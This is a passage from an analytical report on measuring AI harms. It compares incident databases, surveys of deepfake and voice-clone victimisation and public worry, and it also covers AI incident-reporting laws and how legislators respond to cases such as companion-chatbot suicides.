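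Small numbers also make a high correlation almost impossible. Suppose that California averaged nine collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and that the database included a random 7 percent of them. Even with this fair sample, the correlation would be only about 0.4, because a month could have no entries or two by chance. The actual correlation of 0.123 is well below that, so sparse data probably explain only part of the mismatch.

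The database's severity ratings did not identify the worst failures, though a database of notable failures should at least do that. None of the 75 incidents had the highest rating, even though a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018. The ratings come from a field that reflects analysts' judgments about national security, so they are a poor measure of physical injury.

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts who know the industry can still learn from the entries. In their own reading, they excluded the Tesla cases and concentrated on California. From the reports they identified Waymo's first incident there in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023, and they say that two of these events matched important changes in the collision data. This is weak evidence because they already knew the industry's history and had the California figures. A fairer test would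 use experts who had seen neither.

The comparison also covers only one industry. The database may be more complete for deaths that lead to lawsuits, because journalists can find those in court records. It is probably less complete for harms that are easier to miss, such as biased hiring decisions or bad advice from chatbots. The California test suggests that the records are badly incomplete, but it doesn't show that they miss many serious harms, because most of the missing collisions may have been minor.

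### Deepfakes without a true count

No authority counts deepfakes the way California counts collisions. Abraham and colleagues applied a similar method to 296 deepfake incidents in the database between March 2017 and September 2025. They had no equivalent of miles driven to use as a denominator, so they used the popularity of eight free deepfake programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They measured popularity by stars, which users give to programs much like bookmarks, and counted a star at half its value after two years.

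They then estimated how many incidents to expect each month from the programs' popularity, the number of Google searches for "deepfake" and the passage of time. They looked for lasting changes in the difference between the expected and actual numbers, and found one in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. They call the 60 months before the change "dormant" and the 43 months after it "endemic", because the adjusted risk rose and stayed above its earlier level.

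The result held across changes to several settings, including the rate at which GitHub stars lost value. But every version relied on the assumption that stars track the use of deepfake tools. People can star a program without running it, and fraudsters can make many fakes on a paid website without using GitHub.

The choice of denominator matters most for recent months. From February to September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period the researchers identified. Relative to the software's popularity, measured by stars, the risk was back near its historical average. If actual use had grown more slowly than the number of stars, the estimated risk would be higher. The whole period since March 2022 is "endemic mitigated" in the paper's six-phase scheme but "endemic unmitigated" in its simpler one. The researchers prefer the second label because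 nobody has shown that any measure has lastingly reduced the risk.

Changes in the editors' work may also have affected the timing of the 2023 surge. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) found that the database took in fewer reports in 2022, and attributed the drop to limited data collection rather than fewer incidents. Unless the editors later added the missing reports, part of the surge reflects their return to normal work.

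Around August 2020, the database was recording only about one deepfake incident every three months, so a few cases could change the result. The paper reports that deepfake risk fell significantly after TikTok introduced a policy that month, while later laws and international declarations had no such effect. The fall could instead reflect a period with few incidents or an editor too busy to record them.

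### How the news shapes the mix

If databases miss some kinds of harm more often than others, they will also give a false picture of which harms are most common. The AI Incident Database's editors (2026) acknowledge that deepfake scams are common among its new entries partly because the news covers them heavily.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports in the OECD's automated monitor into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that over time some themes have taken up a growing share of coverage and others a declining share, while attention to the rest has risen and fallen.

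A harm's share of recorded incidents can fall even when the harm has become more common. Suppose the monitor records 50 health incidents among 500 in one year, and 80 among 1,600 in the next. Health incidents have risen by 60 percent, but their share has halved from 10 to 5 percent because other incidents grew faster. The shares must add up to 100 percent, so a sharp rise in deepfake stories will make some other theme appear to decline.

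Changes in the monitor's methods can also look like trends. The OECD began using language models to classify incidents in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older ones to match. It warns that articles appearing more than four days after an event are likely to enter the monitor as a separate event. A scandal that returns to the news with each court hearing could therefore become several incidents, although a later step tries to merge similar ones. The overall trend is uncertain too. The OECD's website describes incidents as a falling share of AI news, while a January 2026 presentation, *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), describes that share as stable.

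Coverage also depends on where a newspaper is published. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to sort 12,385 English-language articles that described negative effects of AI. The articles appeared in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The table shows the share of each country's articles that covered each of three types of risk, and one article could cover several.

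| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

A country with more AI fraud should have more articles about it, so these differences between countries don't prove that the news is distorted. Differences between outlets in the same country are harder to explain this way. In the United States, 43.1 percent of articles in right-leaning outlets covered malicious use, compared with 36.2 percent in left-leaning ones. For economic, social and environmental harm, the figures were 25.7 and 36.7 percent.

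Outlets could also mean different things by the same type of harm. Right-leaning outlets covered discrimination more often than left-leaning ones (36.1 percent versus 24.9 percent), but many of their examples were chatbots that seemed biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets described mortgage programs that rejected applicants of colour and the arrest of a pregnant woman after a mistaken face match. A database that collected articles from only one side might include many discrimination cases but still miss most of the people harmed.

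Overreliance on AI and the loss of human control over decisions received the least attention across the six countries, appearing in 9.3 percent of articles. Harm from trusting a chatbot too much may therefore be underrepresented in the news even before a database editor chooses what to log. However, the researchers could read only 17.5 percent of the articles they had identified because of paywalls and missing pages, so the results describe free news better than subscription newspapers.

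*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a wider study of 27 countries by the same researchers, found that news coverage focused most on risks to society, followed by risks to legal rights. Existential risks came fifth of six categories, ahead of environmental ones, although they may dominate some public arguments about AI.

### The problem of attribution

Even a complete list of incidents would not settle how much of each harm to attribute to AI. Suppose hackers spend months tricking a cryptocurrency exchange's employees, then hijack an AI tool the exchange had installed and steal $1 billion. One investigator might attribute the whole loss to the tool, while another might object that every other step needed no AI.

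Under the OECD's broad definition, a database could reasonably log the theft as an AI incident. It would count as only one incident, but the money lost would exceed the $893 million in losses from all the complaints mentioning AI that the FBI received in 2025.

How much of that sum belongs in the year's total depends on what the hackers would have done without the tool. All of it belongs if they had no other way in, and none of it does if they had an equally good alternative. If investigators think there was a 60 percent chance that the theft would have succeeded anyway, the expected loss due to AI is 40 percent of $1 billion, or $400 million. If they put the chance at 90 percent, the expected loss is $100 million, so a disagreement about one theft could change the year's total by $300 million.

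The label "AI-enabled theft" also covers cases that may call for different policies. Restricting criminals' access to powerful models would do little about a tool the victim had installed, but limiting what such tools can reach inside a company might do more.

### What the law requires companies to report

Governments can rely less on the press by requiring companies to report incidents, as California does for self-driving cars being tested. Newer laws apply similar requirements to other AI systems, though mostly for serious incidents.

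Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Under the draft guidance described in OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, violations of fundamental rights and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The duty was originally due to start in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

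In July 2026 the EU postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the postponed sections, which include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents, is in a different chapter, so its formal start date may be open to argument, but it can have little practical effect until those rules apply.

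Providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes. The July changes did not suspend the duties that already applied to general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. Neither reporting duty requires the authorities to publish individual reports.

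California's law on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, covers a narrower set of events. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them (Mayer Brown, 2025). If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives loss of control and malicious misuse as examples of reportable incidents. The public can't obtain the reports through the state's public records law (California Legislature), but from 2027 the office will release anonymised, combined information each year (McGuireWoods, 2025).

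New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives frontier developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Members of the public will also be able to report incidents, which could bring in cases that a developer has missed or would prefer not to report. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, written before the final amendments, said the office was expected to publish annual reports on its findings, which would provide less information than access to each case.

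These laws should produce better records of the most serious failures, but they will add little information about everyday harm. A man who loses his savings to a voice-cloning scam is unlikely to appear in either state's reports on frontier models. A jobseeker wrongly rejected by a high-risk system may appear in the European reports, but only if the provider learns what happened. Abraham and colleagues recommend extending Article 73 to all types of incident and giving companies some legal protection when they disclose near misses.

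More reports still wouldn't show whether a system was becoming safer unless companies also disclosed how much people used it. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York's form must include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved a model in internal use. The form has no measure of use comparable to the miles that California's test cars drove.

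## Whether worry follows experience of AI harm

The incident databases are too patchy to show whether people worry more about AI than the harm justifies. Surveys that ask people what has happened to them offer a better comparison. If worry follows experience, people who have suffered an AI harm should worry about it more than others, and so should the groups that suffer it most.

### Victimisation and worry among Australian teenagers

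An Australian survey measured online sexual victimisation, AI's part in it and worry about AI-faked images in the same people. Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026), in *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*, questioned 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 in March and April 2026. They asked whether, before the age of 18, anyone had shared sexual images of the respondent online without consent, or any adult had asked the respondent online to talk about sex or send sexual images. Victims then said whether any of the incidents had involved AI, for example to alter an image or change a voice. All respondents also rated how worried they were that someone might use AI to fake an image of them or of a person close to them.

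In all, 14.9 percent of respondents had experienced at least one of the two kinds. By coincidence, 14.9 percent of these victims said that AI was involved. The share of all respondents with an AI-involved experience was therefore

0.149 × 0.149 ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percent,

which is about 42 people. By contrast, 33.9 percent were at least moderately worried about fake images, roughly 15 times as many.

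Personal experience can't explain most of this worry. Even if every respondent in the 2.2 percent was worried, they would make up only 6.5 percent of the worried teenagers. Including friends' experiences raises that share to at most about 12 percent, because only 3.9 percent of respondents had either been victims in an incident involving AI or had a friend who had. The true figure for friends is probably higher, because respondents would know of a case only if the friend had mentioned both the incident and the use of AI.

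Victims may still worry more than other teenagers. If 80 percent of those with an AI-involved experience were worried, compared with 32.9 percent of everyone else, the overall share of worried teenagers would still be 33.9 percent. The report breaks worry down by gender but doesn't compare victims with other respondents, so it can't show whether experience makes someone more worried.

Some victims couldn't tell whether AI was involved. A girl will usually know that a picture she never posed for is fake, but she may not know that a man used AI to sound like a boy her own age. Cubitt and colleagues counted "don't know" as "no", so they regard their figures for AI as conservative. But undercounting can't account for the gap between worry and victimisation. Even if AI had played a part in every case, the victims would be 14.9 percent of respondents, less than half the share who were worried.

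The worry question also includes images that aren't sexual and images of other people, while the victimisation questions cover only sexual harm to the respondent. The sharing of sexual images, the closest match to the worry question, had happened to 6.4 percent of respondents. Of those victims, 26.0 percent said AI was involved, or about 1.7 percent of the sample. That figure omits fakes that nobody shared or that the victim never found out about.

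A question that covers all of childhood also poorly measures a harm that is growing quickly. Half of the victims were 14 or younger at the first incident, which for this age group means early 2025 at the latest. A teenager worried about fake images in 2026 may be thinking of tools that hardly anyone at school had when she was 14. Her risk over the next year could be much higher than the lifetime figure suggests.

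AI may also have changed how some offenders work without adding many victims. A 2021 Australian study that used the same two questions found that 21.3 percent of respondents had been victims, more than in 2026. The comparison gives no sign that AI has increased the total, but it doesn't prove that the problem has shrunk, because the samples differed.

### Boys, girls and the risk–fear paradox

The results by gender look like the risk–fear paradox in street crime.

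| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Any online sexual victimisation | 18.9% | 10.6% |
| Victims who said AI was involved | 9.0% | 26.6% |
| AI-involved victimisation as a share of all respondents | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| At least moderately worried about fake images | 38.5% | 29.7% |
| Very or extremely worried | 15.9% | 13.3% |

Girls were more worried, but boys were more likely to report victimisation that involved AI. Cubitt and colleagues conclude that AI-facilitated victimisation "disproportionately targeted boys", which is a stronger claim than their data support. The test they report compares male victims with female victims, and only 92 of the victims were boys. About 24 of the male victims and 17 of the 186 female victims reported AI involvement. Among all boys and girls, including non-victims, the difference is 1.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of at least 1.3 points, so it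 could be due to chance. For image sharing alone, the shares are closer still, at 1.9 percent of boys and 1.5 percent of girls.

A few false answers could also produce a result like this. If one boy in a hundred said yes to everything as a joke, that would add nine or ten false cases, more than a third of the 24. The researchers removed 16 respondents who failed their quality checks, but these checks can't catch everyone.

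The difference in worry is uncertain too. Girls were clearly more likely to be at least moderately worried, but the difference in the share who were very or extremely worried was small and wasn't statistically significant. The survey therefore shows that girls worry somewhat more without reporting a higher rate of AI-involved victimisation, but it doesn't clearly show that they worry more despite a lower risk.

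Girls' worry about AI may instead follow their experience of sexual harassment in general. They were nearly twice as likely as boys to have suffered some form of online sexual victimisation, and 28.5 percent of girls had a friend who had suffered it, compared with 17.0 percent of boys. A girl whom adult strangers have asked for pictures has good reason to think about what someone could do with her photographs, whether or not AI was involved. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether past victims of any kind are more worried about fake images.

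An earlier British survey found a similar pattern for online harms in general. In *Women are less comfortable expressing opinions online than men*, Stevens, Enock and colleagues (2024) asked 1,992 UK adults in June 2023 about 15 harms, including trolling, stalking and threats. They asked separately whether people had seen each harm happen to others, been a direct target of it, or feared it. Women were more afraid than men of all 15, but men were more often the targets of hate speech, misinformation, trolling and threats of physical violence. About half of women and a third of men feared receiving such threats.

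Women were more often the targets of misogyny, cyberstalking and unwanted sexual pictures, and more of them said that something online had left them sad, angry or physically unwell. On Warr's model, that could justify greater fear at the same level of risk.

Stevens and colleagues also asked people who had some fear where it came from, and let them choose several answers. The most common answer was the media, chosen by 65 percent of women and 60 percent of men. Only about 30 percent of each group chose personal experience, fewer than the 37 percent of women who chose a female friend's experience. These results fit the Australian ones, in which far more teenagers worried than could have been victims, though this survey wasn't about AI and people don't always know what made them afraid.

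As with street crime, fear may also reduce the number of victims. Fifty-four percent of women and 40 percent of men said their fears made them less likely to share photographs online, which leaves fewer pictures to turn into fakes.

### Whom the teenagers told

In the Australian study, 65.7 percent of victims had told someone. Of the 188 who had, 18.7 percent had told an AI system such as ChatGPT and 13.2 percent had told an authority, which could be the police, a teacher, a doctor, a counsellor or a helpline.

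The report presents these as shares of all victims, but its chart shows that they are shares of the 188. About 12 percent of all victims told an AI and 9 percent told an authority. That is a difference between roughly 35 people and 25, which is weak evidence that teenagers prefer to confide in an AI. The figures better support the conclusion that official records miss most of these cases, since around nine in ten victims told no authority.

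The share of victims who told no other person is unclear. The report gives 35.4 percent in its results but "more than two-in-five" in its conclusion. The second figure fits the report's finding that only 18.9 percent of those who told an AI had also told a human. If that finding is right, about 44 percent of victims had told only a chatbot or nobody at all.

### Seeing AI content and suffering harm from it

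A much-quoted British figure seems to show that AI harm is very common. *How do people feel about AI?*, a joint study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 about four online harms that may have been AI-generated: fraud, deepfakes, false information, and content that promotes violence, abuse or hate. It found that 67 percent had encountered at least one a few times, and 39 percent had encountered at least one many times. The two groups overlap, presumably because someone can encounter one harm a few times and another many times.

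The survey's sample was good. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports that the research organisation recruited its panel at random, interviewed some people by telephone, and got answers from 62 percent of those it invited. The Australian researchers invited 39,196 people from an online panel to get 1,894 respondents, and used quotas to match the population.

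However, the British question measured exposure rather than loss. Suppose one man scrolls past a fake video of a footballer, a second deletes a fake bank email, and a third sends his savings to a criminal. All three have encountered a harm that may have been AI-generated, but only the third has lost anything. The wording "may have been" means the answers could also include scams and lies made without AI. For each of the four harms, at least 20 percent of respondents were unsure whether AI had generated what they saw.

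Exposure depends partly on where people spend their time. Among those aged 18 to 24, 85 percent had encountered deepfakes, while people aged 65 to 74 most often reported fraud (57 percent). Men reported more exposure than women to all four harms. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that some women may avoid such content by limiting what they do and share online.

The survey also found that 94 percent were very or somewhat concerned about the spread of harmful AI-generated content. The question wasn't about respondents' own safety, so it measured general concern. Concern this widespread can hardly depend on exposure. If 67 percent had encountered such content and all of them were concerned, people who hadn't encountered it must account for the other 27 percentage points, out of a possible 33.

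Concern about particular uses of AI doesn't depend on having heard of them either. Nearly everyone had heard of driverless cars (93 percent) and police facial recognition (90 percent), but 75 percent were concerned about driverless cars and 39 percent about facial recognition. Only 18 percent had heard of AI that assesses claims for welfare benefits, yet 59 percent were concerned about it, so at least half of those who had never heard of it were concerned once the survey described it. Concern about this use had risen from 44 percent two years earlier without a significant increase in awareness, although the two samples differed somewhat.

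People can reasonably dislike a practice they have only just heard described, but that dislike can't come from experience they know of. The researchers asked about direct experience only for chatbots, because people would struggle to say whether AI had, for example, assessed their loan. A survey can record public opinion about such uses, but it can't easily identify the people harmed by them.

In a New Zealand survey, far more young people had encountered AI-related risks or harms than said they had been personally affected. For *Generative AI And Young People In Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), the online safety organisation Netsafe and its partners surveyed 1,202 people aged 13 to 24. In the previous twelve months, 69 percent had encountered at least one AI-related risk or harm, most often incorrect information (60 percent) or fake or misleading media (37 percent). But when asked which of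 seven listed harms had affected them personally, 74 percent said none.

The most common personal effect, reported by 11 percent, was becoming too reliant on an AI tool. The survey didn't define "too reliant", so this could mean anything from using a chatbot for every essay to depending on it for company. Respondents chose to take part, two thirds were aged 13 to 15, and 70 percent were female, so the percentages don't describe young New Zealanders in general. The gap between exposure and personal effects is more reliable than either figure, because both figures come from the same people.

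### How common sexual deepfakes are

Researchers have measured the prevalence of sexual deepfakes more often than that of most other AI harms, but their estimates vary with the wording. The best-known figure comes from *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in May and June 2023. Of these, 2.2 percent reported having been victims of deepfake pornography since turning 18. This figure combines three acts: creating a video of the respondent (1.2 percent), posting or sending one (1.3 percent) and threatening to do so (1.2 percent). Australia had the highest rate, at 3.7 percent.

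The definition covered only deepfake videos, so it left out the still images that apps for removing clothes from photographs usually produce. Respondents first said whether anyone had digitally altered an image to show them in a nude or sexual way. Those who said yes then said whether it was a video and, if so, whether it was a deepfake.

The same survey gives a higher figure without these restrictions. In *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) report that 8.0 percent of respondents said someone had created a digitally altered sexual image of them, nearly seven times the 1.2 percent for the creation of deepfake videos. The higher figure includes images made with ordinary photo-editing software, so the prevalence of AI-made images was probably between the two. An earlier study cited in *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) found that 14.1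 percent had experienced the creation, distribution or threatened distribution of deepfakes or altered images. These figures are also old, given how much easier the technology has become to use since 2023.

Men were more likely than women to say that someone had made an altered sexual image of them (9.4 percent against 6.6 percent), which resembles the result for Australian boys. But across all the forms of image-based abuse in the survey, women reported more harm. They were more likely to say their mental health had suffered, while men were more likely to find the incident funny or flattering. One man described his experience as soldiers having a laugh. In a count of victims, his case has the same weight as that of a woman who fears for her job.

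These results seem to clash with a figure quoted by Netsafe, that about 99 percent of deepfakes depict women or girls, but the surveys count people rather than deepfakes. A thousand videos of one actress would count a thousand times towards the Netsafe figure but only once in a survey. Women may also be less likely to learn of a fake if it circulates in a private group chat, and a survey can't count victims who don't know about the fake.

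According to *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online, identified 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. One offender can generate hundreds of videos, so this increase doesn't mean that 265 times as many children became victims. Conversely, a database could list South Korea's August 2024 wave of sexual deepfakes as one event, even though it affected more than 500 schools and thousands of victims.

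The share of reports to Netsafe's helpline that mention generative AI has also risen, from about 3 in every 1,000 in 2024 to about 14 in the first half of 2026. Sexual images of real people fell from just over half of these AI-related reports to under a quarter, but they probably still grew as a share of all reports. Some of that growth could come from greater awareness that AI can produce such images. Netsafe warns that its reports reflect who seeks help as well as how much harm occurs.

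### Voice-clone fraud

Voice-clone fraud is better documented in terms of exposure and individual cases than prevalence. In the best-known case of AI impersonation, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues. But *The Deepfakes We Missed* finds that scams aimed at families, such as a call from a supposed grandchild in trouble, make up a larger share of reported incidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systematic data on the prevalence and severity of harm from AI-generated content as limited.

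The surveys of exposure don't supply the missing data. In Britain, 58 percent of respondents had encountered fraud that may have been AI-generated, and 24 percent of the young New Zealanders surveyed had encountered scams that used AI. Neither figure separates cloned voices from fake advertisements or well-written emails, or shows how many people lost money.

Voice-cloning fraud is hard to measure with surveys because victims may not know whether the voice was cloned. A grandmother may believe that she spoke to her grandson, or blame a bad line for the way he sounded. Other victims may think an ordinary impostor used AI, so an estimate could be too low or too high. This is less of a problem with sexual deepfakes, because most people know whether they posed for a picture.

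### Worry, records and victimisation by type of harm

The table compares the three measures for eight types of harm. The figures come from different countries, age groups and periods, so a difference within a row is only a rough guide. An empty cell means the surveys and databases discussed so far offer no suitable figure, not that the harm is rare. The table omits the British figures of 94 and 67 percent because they measure general concern and exposure rather than worry and victimisation.

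Only fake images of teenagers have an entry in all three columns. For driverless cars and AI-enabled crime in general, there is evidence of worry and some record of incidents, but no survey estimate of victimisation. The reverse is true of overreliance on AI, which builds up too gradually for the incident databases to capture.

| Type of harm | Worry | Recorded incidents | Victimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
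| Fake images of teenagers | 33.9% at least moderately worried, for themselves or someone close (Cubitt and colleagues) | 3,443 AI-generated child abuse videos in 2025 (*The Deepfakes We Missed*) | About 1.7% had sexual images shared in incidents involving AI (Cubitt and colleagues) |
| Sexual approaches by adults to teenagers, involving AI | | | About 1.0% (Cubitt and colleagues) |
| Sexual deepfakes of adults | | Some of the 296 deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database, 2017–2025 | 2.2% for deepfake videos (Umbach and colleagues); 8.0% for the creation of any altered image (Umbach and colleagues) |
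| Voice-clone fraud | | More reports of scams aimed at families than at companies' executives (*The Deepfakes We Missed*) | |
| Any crime involving AI | 49.7% of Australian adult internet users worried about becoming a victim | 22,364 complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI in 2025 | |
| Crashes of self-driving cars | Most US drivers afraid to ride in one | 75 incidents in the AI Incident Database, 2014 to early 2025 | |
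| Chatbots encouraging self-harm | | 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2025 | |
| Becoming too reliant on AI | | | 11% of a self-selected sample aged 13 to 24 (Netsafe) |

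## What policymakers respond to

Lawmakers have passed AI laws even though nobody knows how common most AI harms are. They may be responding to recorded incidents, public worry, a few shocking cases or expert warnings. Researchers have tried for decades to separate the same influences on crime policy.

### Mood, fear and signal crimes

American prisons provide some of the best evidence that policy can follow public feeling. The political scientist Peter Enns combined decades of poll questions about punishment into a measure of how punitive the public was. In 2014 he reported that changes in this measure since 1953 helped explain changes in the incarceration rate, even after he allowed for crime, drug use, inequality and the party in power. He estimated that if the public had stopped becoming more punitive in the mid-1970s, there would have been about 20 percent fewer incarcerations. His analysis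 of Congress suggested that politicians followed public opinion on punishment more than they led it.

The legal scholar Jonathan Simon put more of the responsibility on officials. In *Governing Through Crime* (2007), he argued that American politicians since the 1960s had used fear of crime to justify their authority, and that the practice had spread to schools, workplaces and families. If he is right, a poll that finds widespread fear may partly measure the effect of earlier political campaigns. Politicians can exploit a fear they didn't create, so both accounts may be partly true.

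The criminologist Martin Innes studied why some incidents affect people far more than their number would suggest. He used the term "signal crime" for an incident that changes how people think about their safety or how they behave. A vandalised bus shelter may make residents feel less safe than a burglary does, because they pass the shelter every day. In the early 2000s, English police forces tried the idea by asking residents which local problems made them feel unsafe and tackling those first. This made policing more responsive to residents' worries, but they were unlikely to name crimes they never saw, such as violence in a neighbour's home.

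### How politicians misread their voters

Politicians who try to follow public opinion may misjudge it. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) compared what American state legislators and candidates believed about opinion in their districts with a large survey of voters. Across 3,765 responses in 2012 and 2014, politicians of both parties overestimated support for conservative policies, by more than 20 percentage points on gun control. In districts where most people favoured same-sex marriage, Republican politicians believed on average that opponents outnumbered supporters by three to one.

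The politicians did know which districts were more conservative than others. Suppose 40, 50 and 60 percent of voters in three districts hold a conservative view, and their representatives guess 55, 65 and 75 percent. The guesses rank the districts correctly, but the first representative wrongly believes that most voters in the district hold the view.

Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians are misled by the people who contact them. In a 2008 survey, Republican citizens were 39 percent more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, but something similar could easily happen with AI. AI companies, campaigners and bereaved parents all have strong reasons to approach a legislator, while someone who lost $200 to a voice-cloning scam probably hasn't even told the police.

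Better information about constituents' opinions can change how legislators vote. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls from constituents, or a single poll of their opinions, had this effect.

### What officials think about AI

American state legislators already favoured regulating AI before ChatGPT appeared. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 of them in late 2021 and early 2022 for *How New Issues Become Polarized*. Of these, 65 percent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73 percent considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. Almost all (96 percent) supported the careful management of AI, but few people would disagree with that wording. Only about 2 percent of the legislators invited took part, and those with an interest in AI were probably more likely to reply.

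By 2026, AI was near the top of the agenda in Washington. Penta's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) describes a poll of 2,060 federal policymakers, senior staff and other "key opinion formers" between February and April. Respondents were asked which three of 18 areas most needed more federal regulation, and 51 percent included AI, compared with 34 percent for cryptocurrencies and 27 percent for health care costs. Penta is a consultancy that advises companies on policy, and its figures don't separate elected politicians from the other respondents.

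The public seemed to agree, as 65 percent of the 1,330 American adults surveyed by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March 2026 said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The two figures don't show that the public was keener than officials to regulate AI, because choosing it as one of three priorities is a stricter test than agreeing that the government has done too little. Only 6 percent of registered voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their top two issues. The public may therefore care less about AI than officials do, but those voters were choosing among all political issues, while Penta's list contained only issues that might be regulated.

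Officials are more divided by party than the public is. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans told Annenberg that the government had done too little. For NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, a journalist sorted 256 members by their public statements and the bills they supported. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans seemed generally positive about AI, while nearly 60 percent of the Democrats seemed generally critical. The journalist calls the method subjective, and about a dozen Democrats moved out of the "critical" group after she asked members to check their classification. A politician can also be positive about AI and want some rules for it.

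The explanations she heard for the divide included President Trump's opposition to strict regulation, competition with China and AI companies' spending on the elections. These explanations had little to do with how much harm AI causes. Officials therefore also respond to party leaders and donors, whatever they think of incidents and public worry.

In Britain, Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that 44 percent of Members of Parliament were optimistic about AI, but only 23 percent felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. A poll suggests that by early 2025 the public wanted stricter rules on AI than ministers did (TIME, *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*). Since then, a new prime minister has appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet, according to Fortune (2026).

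### Stories, facts and votes

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports an experiment that tested whether stories interest American state legislators more than facts. In late 2021, the researchers worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 legislators, almost all of those in the country. Some received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a mistaken facial recognition match. Others received neutral expert information, and a control group received only a description of the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on the material, registered for a webinar or attended it.

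Stories raised legislators' engagement by 30 percent compared with a control group that received a basic email, and expert information raised it about as much. The 30 percent is a relative increase, so if 10 in 100 legislators had responded to the basic email, 13 in 100 would have responded to a story. In both parties, stories about ethical harm raised engagement as much as stories about economic competition.

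The experiment is good evidence that one person's case can get a legislator's attention, but a legislator who clicks on a link won't necessarily vote for a law. The factual emails did just as well as the stories, so the experiment doesn't show that legislators ignore numbers.

Jacobson and colleagues followed several state bills from first hearing to final vote. In 2019, supporters of an Idaho bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first argued that such software could be racially biased. A representative of defence lawyers called this "a theoretical potential problem" and said the unfairness in the existing bail system was real. The sponsor then dropped the requirement to show that the software was free of bias and emphasised transparency instead. The bill passed unanimously, although lawmakers had not found out how often the software was wrong.

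Illinois legislators were less united when a bill would have produced evidence of harm. In 2019 they agreed across party lines that employers must tell applicants when AI analyses their video interviews. The bill passed its House committee without debate or witnesses. Two years later, an amendment required some employers who relied on AI to report the race and ethnicity of the people they interviewed and hired. A small group of Republicans voted against it, and critics considered even a reporting duty too burdensome for small businesses.

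### Companion chatbots: from a death to a law

The laws on companion chatbots show how a signal event can lead to legislation. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company that October. In August 2025 a Californian couple sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT. Parents from both families testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September.

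On 13 October 2025 California's governor signed Senate Bill 243, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. At least every three hours, the companies must also remind users they know to be children to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. New York had passed a shorter law that spring.

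Legislators had little evidence of how common the harm was. That summer the American charity Common Sense Media had reported that 72 percent of teenagers surveyed had used an AI companion at least once, but this measured exposure rather than harm. OpenAI published its estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning two weeks after the governor signed the bill, and the estimate covered users of all ages. The AI Incident Database has only two matching cases for 2024.

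The law was still defensible, because the evidence needed to justify a measure depends on how much of a burden it imposes. A few well-documented deaths are enough to show that a safeguard is missing. Referring a distressed user to a helpline is a small burden, and a user who didn't need the referral loses almost nothing.

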